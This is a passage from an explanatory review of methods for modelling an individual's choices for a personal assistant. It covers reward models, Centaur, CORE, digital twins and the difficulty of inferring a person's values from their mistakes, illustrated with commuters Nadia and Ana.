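The method also has trouble with open-ended text. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to language models' answers, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions on dilemmas and films. They did not test the answer dimensions on people. The named dimensions also describe what someone likes, not how they decide. Nadia can see from a profile that she values short journeys, but not that yesterday's late bus is still on her mind. She could inspect that only in a model with a memory process.

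### Which approach suits which decision

No study described here compares a fitted cognitive model with a personalised reward model on the same people's choices, so the recommendations below are based on separate experiments. The amounts of data mentioned are roughly those used in the experiments, not minimum requirements.

| Kind of decision | Data from the person | What to try first | Main risk |
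|---|---|---|---|
| Judging open-ended text, such as draft emails | None, or up to about 50 comparisons | A reward model trained on many people | It suits unusual users badly |
| Judging open-ended text | Hundreds of comparisons | A mixture of shared reward functions, kept only if it beats the shared model on held-out choices | The personal part may add nothing |
| Choosing among films, wines or similar items | About 20 choices | Named dimensions that the user can edit | The user may approve an inaccurate profile |
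| Choosing from short menus with known features | About 25 well-chosen questions | The hybrid, with many example menus for training | The theory of errors may be wrong for this task |
| Choosing from menus with many features | Few choices each from a large number of people | A statistical model of context effects | It may predict well but infer the wrong values |
| Judging pairs with a few clear features, such as kidney patients | Dozens to hundreds of choices | Logistic regression, then a model with editing rules | The two may predict equally well with different rules |
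| Repeating a choice and seeing the results, such as a commute | A few dozen choices with their outcomes | An instance-based learning model | The record may omit outcomes that matter to the person |

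## Comparing it with language models trained on human behaviour

Personalised reward models learn what people like, whereas some language models learn to predict what people do from written records of psychology experiments. If such a model could predict Nadia's choice in any situation described in words, nobody would have to choose features, write memory equations or fit a learning rate for her.

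### Centaur

The best-known of these models is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices in these transcripts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

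The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's error on their choices, measured as average negative log-likelihood, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive and statistical models built for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to the choice the person made, and the task-specific models gave 57%. Centaur predicted best in all but one experiment. On a game with three options, when the closest games in its training data had two, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the cognitive model.

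However, the comparison doesn't show that Centaur would beat a cognitive model fitted to one person. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, so a model of gambling couldn't represent one participant as more cautious than another. Centaur could adjust its predictions to a participant's caution using their earlier choices in the same session.

In one case study, the researchers fitted cognitive models to individuals who chose between two products after reading four expert ratings of each. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. A model based on this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, against 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them,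 people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and trusting the best experts, the score fell to 71.7. The new rule was short and readable and fitted about as well as Centaur, but the researchers designed it after looking at these participants' choices, so it still needs a test on new people. Centaur's most practical use for someone building a reference model may be finding the choices that a rule misses.

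### Much smaller models

Language models with far fewer parameters than Centaur's 70 billion can predict people about as well in familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on Centaur's data. Eight of them, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, had errors from 0.509 to 0.537 on held-out participants, while their reproduction of Centaur had an error of 0.524. The smallest of these models also matched Centaur when they let training adjust more of it. These errors are averaged over tasks instead of choices, so they are not comparable with the 0.44 above.

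Size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. There the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had no training on human choices.

A 0.6-billion-parameter model could run on Nadia's laptop, which would keep her travel records private. But it would be reliable only for tasks like those in its training data, few of which resemble choosing a dentist. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, which is another way to estimate the consistency limit, without asking anyone the same question twice. If a small language model predicts Ana's routes better than her IBL model does, the IBL model fails to capture something about how she chooses them.

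### How CORE remembers

In October 2026, Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's developers, published *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. The paper presents CORE, a model built from a few established ideas about memory. CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur, and had no prior training on ordinary text.

CORE takes the transcript of a session and converts it into speech sounds, each represented by 128 numbers. The sounds pass one at a time through six layers of memory. Each layer does the following:

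1. **Forget.** It multiplies what it has stored by forgetting factors between 0 and 1.
2. **Predict.** It computes a key from the current input, which works like a label, and retrieves whatever the faded memory holds under that key.
3. **Find the error.** It subtracts this prediction from the actual input.
4. **Store.** It multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to memory under the same key.
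5. **Retrieve.** It computes a query from the current input and retrieves the stored contents, weighted by how closely each key matches the query.
6. **Pass on.** It adds what it retrieved to its input and sends the sum to the next layer.

After the last layer, CORE turns the result into a probability for each button the participant could press. Steps 1 to 4 amount to one equation, in which H is the memory (a grid of numbers), x the input, k the key, α the forgetting factors and β the learning rates:

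H_new = αH_old + β(x − αH_old k)kᵀ

If we reduce the memory to one value per option and remove forgetting, this becomes the simple learning rule for Nadia, in which a learning rate of 0.5 lowered the bus's value from 0.60 to 0.30 after the delay. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the value first fades to 0.54 and then falls to 0.27.

The keys let CORE generalise from one option to similar ones, which Nadia's simple model can't do. Suppose the keys for the bus and the train have a similarity of 0.5. Without forgetting, the late bus lowers the train's value too, from 0.50 to 0.35, because half of the change carries over. An IBL model also generalises this way, but its designer has to supply the similarities, whereas CORE learns its keys from data.

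### CORE's predictions

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in 62 studies, where participants always responded by pressing buttons. They tested it on 597,873 choices from held-out sessions. They also tested versions of CORE with one part removed, and a Transformer (the standard design for language models) with the same number of layers as CORE.

| Model | Total negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
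|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 64% |
| CORE, storing inputs instead of errors | 266,995 | 64% |
| CORE, without forgetting | 276,055 | 63% |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 58% |
| CORE, with one layer | 361,488 | 55% |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 52% |

CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47 of them. The Transformer result is stronger evidence for CORE's design, because both models learned from the same sessions. The Transformer used word fragments instead of speech sounds, but giving CORE word fragments raised its error by only 7,014, about a tenth of its lead over the Transformer.

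The comparison with Centaur probably gives CORE an advantage, because Centaur was trained on only some of these experiments and the researchers had also rewritten the transcripts. Even the one-layer version of CORE, which imitated people poorly, had a lower total error than Centaur.

The table also shows that removing learning from prediction errors, one of the best-known principles in psychology, raised CORE's error by less than 2%, while removing five of its six layers raised it by 38%. Nearly all neural networks stack layers, so much of CORE's success may have little to do with the theories of memory behind it.

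### Which human effects CORE reproduces

The researchers also ran CORE on its own, as a simulated participant, to check whether it reproduced the main findings of the original experiments. It reproduced 50 of 67 findings. The version without forgetting reproduced 42, and the one-layer version only 22.

| Kind of task | Effects reproduced | Example of an effect CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring options | 11 of 11 | None |
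| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 | People do better when they also learn what the other option would have paid |
| Risk and delay | 9 of 13 | People prefer the option that wins more often, even if the options are worth the same |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Clearer instructions make people plan more |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | People learn two rules better one at a time than mixed together |
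| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 | The framing of a moral dilemma changes people's answers |

Six of the 17 misses went in the right direction but were not statistically significant. Even when Binz and Schulz drew new samples from the human participants, they found some of these effects only 65% to 85% of the time.

CORE did worst on language and social judgment, which make up much of a personal assistant's work. It did not reproduce people's ability to detect ungrammatical sentences, or a context effect in which adding an inferior third product makes people favour quality over price, much like the decoy effect that De Peuter and colleagues modelled. Binz and Schulz think many of these tasks depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, and CORE has only processed transcripts of experiments. It could not tell a polite reply to Nadia's landlord from a rude one. Developers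 might get around this by pairing CORE with a language model, or by training a language model to follow a cognitive model's equations.

### What these models contain about one person

Centaur, its smaller relatives and CORE each have one set of parameters for everybody. They contain nothing about Nadia until somebody supplies a record of her choices, and the only way to change their predictions about her is to supply a different record. CORE's memory also starts empty in every session. Most sessions in its data lasted less than an hour, so the data can't show how people remember things over weeks or months. Binz and Schulz say long-term memory still needs to be added.

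CORE has learning rates, but it computes new ones from each input, so it has no fixed learning rate for Nadia that she could inspect or correct. Binz and Schulz write that CORE's principles are interpretable "but its computations are not", and place it between classical cognitive models and black boxes.

A history of choices can help predict what a person will do, as Cross-Centaur showed for related tasks, but a description of the person seems to add very little. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, an enlarged dataset with 208,021 participants. Before each transcript, they put an imaginary interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. Depending on the language model, this changed prediction quality by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard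 deviations. It did not help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

The same paper gives developers a reason not to rely on asking an assistant what its user would do. Companies turn a base model, which predicts the next word in ordinary text, into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In nearly every comparison, the assistant predicted people's choices less well than its base model. The gap was largest on reasoning and language tasks, and it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Training an assistant to give correct answers may remove some of the typical human mistakes that a model must reproduce to predict people. Further training can also improve predictions, since training Centaur on human choices improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

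### Does predicting people amount to modelling their minds?

According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), an early draft of the Centaur paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. The published version calls it only a step towards a unified theory. Orr and colleagues, who include ACT-R's co-developer Christian Lebiere, think it is a step away from one.

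They mainly argue that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. ACT-R, for example, does not allow memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if the training data contained it. If Centaur's predictions failed, the fault might lie in the data, the training method or any of its 70 billion parameters, and the failure would not refute any claim about human thinking. They also object that Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with any model written in a cognitive architecture, although such models exist for some of the same tasks. They see practical uses for Centaur, including personalised predictions, as long as errors would not be dangerous.

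In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-like output that a system works as a human mind does. They gave five general language models a description of one well-known learning task and found that some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, without training on human choices. The test covered only 300 decisions, and they had to estimate each probability by asking the same question 150 times. Still, the result supports their point that very different systems can fit the same behaviour.

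One proposed scoring system bases half of a model's score on whether it contains the mechanisms described by a chosen cognitive theory. This could reward a model for implementing a theory that is wrong about people, so the theory still needs to be tested separately.

A more practical criticism is that a model may predict people's choices well but simulate people poorly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a game in which the better option switches partway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choices better than the original Llama did, but when it played the game alone, some runs never adapted to the switch. On a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a model built for that task predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like simulations in three experiments, so Centaur's ability to simulate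 people seems to depend heavily on the task.

Centaur's developers do not appear to have replied directly to these papers, but other work answers part of the criticism. Some critics suspected that Centaur ignores the task and extrapolates from patterns in a person's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own smaller models by using generic placeholders in place of what people saw and what happened next. Across 27 experiments, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance, so they were using the content of the task, though not necessarily as people do. Oh and Gobet still agree with the critics that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

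*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) defends Centaur as a tool for discovery, reporting that theories developed on its simulated choices can also hold for people. According to the paper, this probably worked in its experiments because the task resembled one in Centaur's training data, participants got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last. Nadia, by contrast, gets feedback on her commute every morning, and each trip affects the next.

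How much this dispute matters for an assistant depends on what the reference model is for. If a safety check only tests whether Nadia would plausibly make a booking, Centaur's lack of a theory doesn't matter as long as its probabilities are accurate. But an assistant that advises her has to distinguish a dislike of the bus from a memory of yesterday's delay, and Centaur can give the same probability in both cases.

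### Digital twins

Many companies and researchers give an ordinary language model a large amount of information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would, without first training it on experiments. They call the result a digital twin.

The main public dataset for this is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 people in the United States for 2.4 hours each on average, with about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. Twins built from these answers are about 72% accurate on other questions, or 88% as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). *Synthetic Personalities* also notes that researchers have yet to publish twins built from records that companies already hold, such as loyalty-card data, which are closer to what an assistant would have.

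Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much of the twins' accuracy, 88% of the human limit, was specific to each person. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and gave their twins the same questions. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from 1.

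| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A language model with no information about the person was only 1.4 points less accurate than the full twin. Once the model had the demographic facts, adding hundreds of survey answers made no significant difference to accuracy. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. But the correlation was only 0.197, which means a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

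Accuracy can be high without any personal information because people's answers tend to cluster. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. A twin that answers 4 for everybody scores 0.89 but does not distinguish between them, while twins that answer 5, 6 and 7 put the three people in the right order and score only 0.67.

Correlations can also mislead, depending on how researchers calculate them. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. An earlier study of twins based on two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it compared each person's answers across different questions. Almost everyone prefers a holiday to a dental filling, so a twin can score well on that measure by predicting what most people like.

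Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation with newer language models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Accuracy on 17 tasks was 68% to 72%. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large. Correlations across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

The twins were also too rational. In one task, only 30% of people consistently chose the more probable outcome, but all the language models did. Five of the models refused a vaccine with a small risk in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases, whereas about 45% of people refused it in earlier research. One newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the others reproduced 5 to 7. A twin that leaves out people's mistakes would be a poor basis for warning Nadia before she makes one. Adding more information also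 helped little in predicting personality, where the survey answers most relevant to the trait worked nearly as well as all of them.

### Twins built from what people write

An assistant is more likely to have its user's messages than 500 survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. They compared the results with the people's real scores, with the same models' answers without the posts, and with random draws from the general population's scores.

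When GPT-4 was given the posts, its predictions of openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, were off by an average of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws. But two small models that received no posts were off by only 0.47. Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, so a model could do well by predicting a high score for everyone.

The errors also differed widely between users, which the average does not show. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom it did worse than the random draws. Longer extracts of people's writing did not reliably reduce the errors. GPT-4 and the three small models in this study are far behind current systems, but the low correlations that Zhang and Ma found for newer models suggest that progress in language models has not yet solved the problem.

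As with Cross-Centaur, a developer can check for this by replacing Nadia's messages with a stranger's and seeing whether the predictions about her get worse. The developer should also report errors separately for people with unusual tastes, since a personal model could help them most.

### Predicting people and performing well

A model that predicts people badly may still do the task well. *S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) compared how well seven open models predict people and how well they do the task. The models included four that return a single quick decision instead of text, and Minitaur, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur.

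In the card-sorting task, the player has to discover a hidden rule, such as matching by colour, that changes without warning. When the models played the task themselves, a decision model called Nox was right most often, at 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. But it predicted people's choices worse than guessing did, typically giving a probability of 21% to the choice a person made. Minitaur predicted people best, though its 26% was barely better than guessing. A developer who chose Nox for its score would have been misled about what a user was about to do.

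The result depends partly on how the researcher turns a model's probabilities into actions. When Hou made every model take its most probable option, Minitaur also sorted the cards best. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, Nox both earned the most and predicted people best among the seven. But a simple learning model fitted to 25 people predicted human choices in that game slightly better than Nox, and it earned less.

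## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

A model that predicts someone's choices accurately will also predict their mistakes. An assistant acting for that person shouldn't copy the mistakes, but a record of choices doesn't show which were mistakes.

### Two explanations of Ana's choice

Ana now cycles to work by route A every day and always saves 3 minutes. Route B saves 4 minutes on 80% of days and nothing on the rest, an average of 3.2 minutes. If all she wants is to save time, she is taking the worse route.

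Poor memories of route B could explain this. In the model of Ana's memory, the effect of one recent wasted trip wears off within days, but having few memories of the route can mislead her for much longer. Nearly half of the people who try route B three times will waste at least one trip, and their average for B will then be 2.67 minutes or less, even if they remember all three trips perfectly. If Ana gives up on B then, she will never correct her impression.

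Caution could explain her choice equally well. Economists often represent caution by making each extra minute worth less than the one before, for example by valuing a saving of x minutes at x^a, with a between 0 and 1. If Ana knows the odds, she prefers route A when

3^a > 0.8 × 4^a

This holds for any a below about 0.78. When a is 0.5, route A is worth 1.73 to her and route B is worth 1.60, which is also the value of a certain saving of 2.56 minutes.

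The two explanations call for different advice. If Ana has poor memories and values every minute equally, switching to route B would save her about 44 minutes over a year of 220 commutes. If she is cautious, with a = 0.5, switching would be as bad for her as losing 0.44 minutes on every trip, so the assistant should not suggest it.

The assistant can try to separate the explanations by telling her the odds and asking her again. If she switches, poor memories were probably the reason. If she stays with route A, the assistant can ask how reliable B would have to be before she took it.

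| Ana's a | Reliability at which she would switch to route B |
|---|---|
| 1 (no caution) | 75% |
| 0.78 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

It should also ask what she would do if route B saved 4 minutes every day. Caution would then give her no reason to refuse route B, so if she still prefers route A, she may like something else about it, or she may not believe the figures.

Even clear answers don't settle whether Ana is making a mistake. Over 220 commutes, route B has about a 96% chance of saving more time in total, so one adviser might say that it is a mistake for her to be cautious about each trip separately. Another might say that wasted mornings are unpleasant and she is entitled to avoid them. The advisers could disagree in this way even if they agreed about everything Ana does and would do.

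### Why more data and simpler explanations are not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this kind of disagreement can remain even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The paper divides a person into values, which give a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the values into behaviour and includes all of the person's forgetfulness and bias.

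Even this observer can't rule out any set of values, because for any set there is a planner that ignores it and simply does what Ana does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some set of values by which its result falls at least half as far short of the best possible result as the worst possible result would.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Here are four descriptions that fit Ana's behaviour perfectly.

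| What Ana values | How she chooses | What an assistant serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows her routine regardless | Anything |
| Doing exactly what she does now | She picks the action she values most | Keep her to her present choices |
| Not doing what she does now | She picks the action she values least | Stop her from making her present choices |
| The opposite of her real values | The opposite of her real planner | Make her journeys slower |

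The argument that simplicity won't exclude these descriptions has four steps.

1. Given any description of Ana's values and planner, one short instruction (apply the planner to the values) produces her behaviour. No description can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. If that program has 1,000 lines, every description needs nearly 1,000.
2. Adding a few lines to that program produces any of the first three descriptions in the table. These descriptions are therefore about as simple as a description can be.
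3. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only two minus signs. A sensible description and its exact opposite are therefore almost equally simple.
4. A sensible description also has to specify how biased Ana is in each situation, which takes more lines. It is therefore probably longer than the first three.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about what counts as rational also differ between and within cultures.

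This is the weakest step, and the paper calls its conclusion a conjecture. The step requires a sensible description to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, not just complicated. If Ana's brain combines what she wants with what she remembers, the shortest program might contain both parts. Even then, simplicity would favour the sensible description over its opposite by only the length of two minus signs, which is a very small difference on which to decide whether to help someone or work against her.

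The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible description is one character long, but only if they already knew which description was sensible.

### Adding assumptions or looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can infer what others want. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observations of behaviour alone can't supply them.

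Cognitive models contain such assumptions too. The model of Ana treats her forgetting as a limitation and saving time as what she wants. Someone who thinks she values the river on route B can object to the model and propose another. It is harder to object to an assumption hidden in a language model's billions of parameters.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player whose hand would lose to only one, unlikely hand. Her opponent is betting with great confidence, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She stays in either way, although winning has exactly opposite values for her in the two cases.

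If the player were a computer program, reading its code could settle the question, because the code would show whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. For a human player, researchers would first have to establish what different brain signals represent. Gaze and response times reveal less about the process.

A simpler test is to watch what she does when she knows the opponent's cards. Telling Ana the odds is the same kind of test. It depends on the normative assumption that her choices show what she wants more reliably when she has the facts, which most people would accept.

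### How wrong assumptions distort inferred values

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts and dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

In their simulations, the robot inferred a person's values from the route they took, but it was wrong about which routes they had considered. For each kind of error they tested, the median loss was zero, because the robot's inferred values usually still led it to act the same way. But when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot assumed they had considered it, the robot sometimes inferred the opposite of what the person valued. If Ana has never heard of a third route along the canal,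 her assistant shouldn't treat her commute as evidence that she dislikes canals.

Developers often assume that people choose the best option most of the time and otherwise make random errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this assumption on simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about controlling random events. Treating these people's errors as random could produce worse estimates of their values than keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias helped, even when its assumed strength was wrong.

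They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer models the bias correctly. In one of their examples, a driver with good foresight merges the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed, though she would do better to wait, and stays in lane if she doesn't care about speed, so the mistake reveals her preference. In tests on 20 randomly generated decision problems, all but one type of bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality at some strength of the bias. The observer in these tests knew the exact bias, which no real assistant will know.

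### How accurate the model of the person has to be

Real models will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters how sensitive the inferred values are to errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming result and one reassuring result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The alarming result is that the model can be arbitrarily close to the truth, for every possible set of values and in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred values can still be more than half the largest possible. The proof covers choices on a continuous scale, such as when to leave home.

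For example, suppose an assistant infers how much Ana minds being late from when she leaves. It assumes that people who mind more leave earlier. This is correct, except that people who don't mind at all have a one-in-a-million chance of leaving within a particular microsecond just after eight. This quirk is so rare that the assistant's model is almost perfect. But if Ana leaves in that microsecond, her departure is thousands of times more likely with the quirk than without it, so she probably doesn't mind being late. The assistant, whose model leaves out the quirk, concludes from her early departure that she minds a lot.

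Hong and colleagues point out that the quirk has to fall exactly where the data fall, which is unlikely unless somebody arranges it. They then prove that the damage is limited under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × error of the model

The model's error is the amount by which its average negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the true process when both use the person's true values. The number c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on those values. If the model's error is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. With the same model error and a c of 0.05, the typical error could be about 0.63.

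Roughly, the condition means that as something becomes more valuable to a person, a choice that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, even though it seems natural. They warn that a developer who relies on the bound where the condition doesn't hold could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

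A model can also predict all of Ana's choices and still be wrong about her values. Suppose she values every minute equally (an a of 1) but has poor memories of route B. A model that assumes she knows the odds can still predict all her choices by setting a to 0.5, so it looks excellent on ordinary tests with held-out data. But the theorem measures the model's error at her true a of 1, where it wrongly predicts that she will take route B. That error is large, so the bound allows a large error in her inferred caution. A developer can't calculate the model's error from her record without already knowing her values.

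Hong and colleagues' proof also assumes that only one set of parameter values fits the data best. It therefore doesn't apply when a modeller fits memory and caution together and finds several combinations that explain Ana's choices equally well.

Their experiments support the more optimistic result. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood their surroundings or were still learning a task, and found that the inferred values became more accurate as the model of their behavior improved. The same was true of data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed good play inferred the wrong position for the pad. However, the researchers pooled the ten players' data into one imitation of a human player, so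 the experiment doesn't show how well this works for individuals.

### Inferring how much a person forgets

If an assistant could measure Ana's memory separately, it would have to guess less about her values. *More Than Irrational*, the study of an assistant that times its hints to a user's forgetting, shows how an assistant might measure memory from behaviour. The simulated users had to look at an object in one room and then walk to whichever of two exits displayed the same object. At each step, they had a fixed chance of losing each memory of the object.

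Different rates of forgetting led to recognisably different behaviour. Users who never forgot looked once and went straight to the right exit. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting at each step looked for longer before leaving, and those with a 70% chance went back to check. Users who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking.

To infer a user's rate, the assistant starts with many candidate rates and simulates what the user might currently remember under each one. After every step, it gives more weight to the candidates under which that step was likely. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant initially favored both 0.4 and 0.6, because both could produce similar actions.

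Ana's assistant could look for similar clues. If she often opens her travel app to check how long route B took last week, she may not trust her memory. But the simulated assistant had a large advantage, because it started with information about the layout, how memories disappeared, and every user's wish to reach the correct exit. It used what users wanted to infer a limitation, whereas most methods for inferring values assume that the limitations are already known. Ana's assistant has no certain information about either her wants or her limitations.

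### People who are still learning

Ana might also be experimenting. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can infer from a person who is still finding out what is best. In their example, a film service user tries several genres before deciding she likes thrillers most. The observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

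The first case is a person whose average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do well by guessing that her latest choice is the best one. If choices are worth between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall is at most 10, the total shortfall from following these guesses is at most 11.

But the observer may never learn how good the other options are. Once the user has settled on thrillers, her choices don't show whether she likes comedies nearly as much or hates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of inferring these values will keep making errors about some learner of this type. An assistant could therefore know her favourite genre and still not know what to suggest when no thrillers are available.

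The observer can learn more from a person who keeps choosing partly at random. Suppose her estimates of the options gradually become correct, and her chance of choosing each option follows the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The observer can then use her long-run choices to work out how much more she values one option than another. If the observer knows how consistently she follows her values, and she watches thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%, thrillers score about 1.39 higher.

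These guarantees don't cover the version of Ana who most needs help. If she wants to save time but gave up on route B too early, she loses an average of 0.2 minutes per trip, and that shortfall never shrinks. An observer who assumes she is learning successfully will take her settled habit as proof that route A is best.

### Whether there are true preferences underneath

So far, the aim has been to find Ana's real preferences beneath her errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that people necessarily have consistent preferences beneath their errors. They criticise a common approach in economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they call this approach preference purification.

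One example is an experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Students who were given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with a mug or the same amounts of money, so the difference seems irrational. But an economist can't tell from this difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

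They argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the person's errors, but nobody explains how the inner agent forms consistent preferences. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then give him perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. Joe now knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find no reason that settles which matters more. If he then follows his inclination and takes whatever is at the front, he hasn't reasoned badly, and there is no hidden preference for an assistant to recover.

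The same problem could arise with Ana. Suppose roadworks mean that both routes save no time on most days, so that A saves 3 minutes with a 25% chance and B saves 4 minutes with a 20% chance. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, so anyone who maximises the average of x^a should make the same choice as before. If Ana now prefers route B, no value of a fits both of her choices. Her assistant could report a compromise value that describes neither choice.

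Some economists propose to correct such inconsistencies with a formula. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model that includes two biases, distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, then removes both biases and uses what remains to choose the treatment. A developer would do much the same by fitting a cognitive model to Ana and then switching off its forgetting. Both methods always produce an answer, whether or not the person would recognise it as their own.

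Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less for the same amount. The final bill is an outside standard that doesn't depend on how customers see the options. Similarly, an assistant can safely correct Nadia if she is about to pay £30 for a ticket that another website sells for £20, but it has no such standard for judging whether she should want cake.

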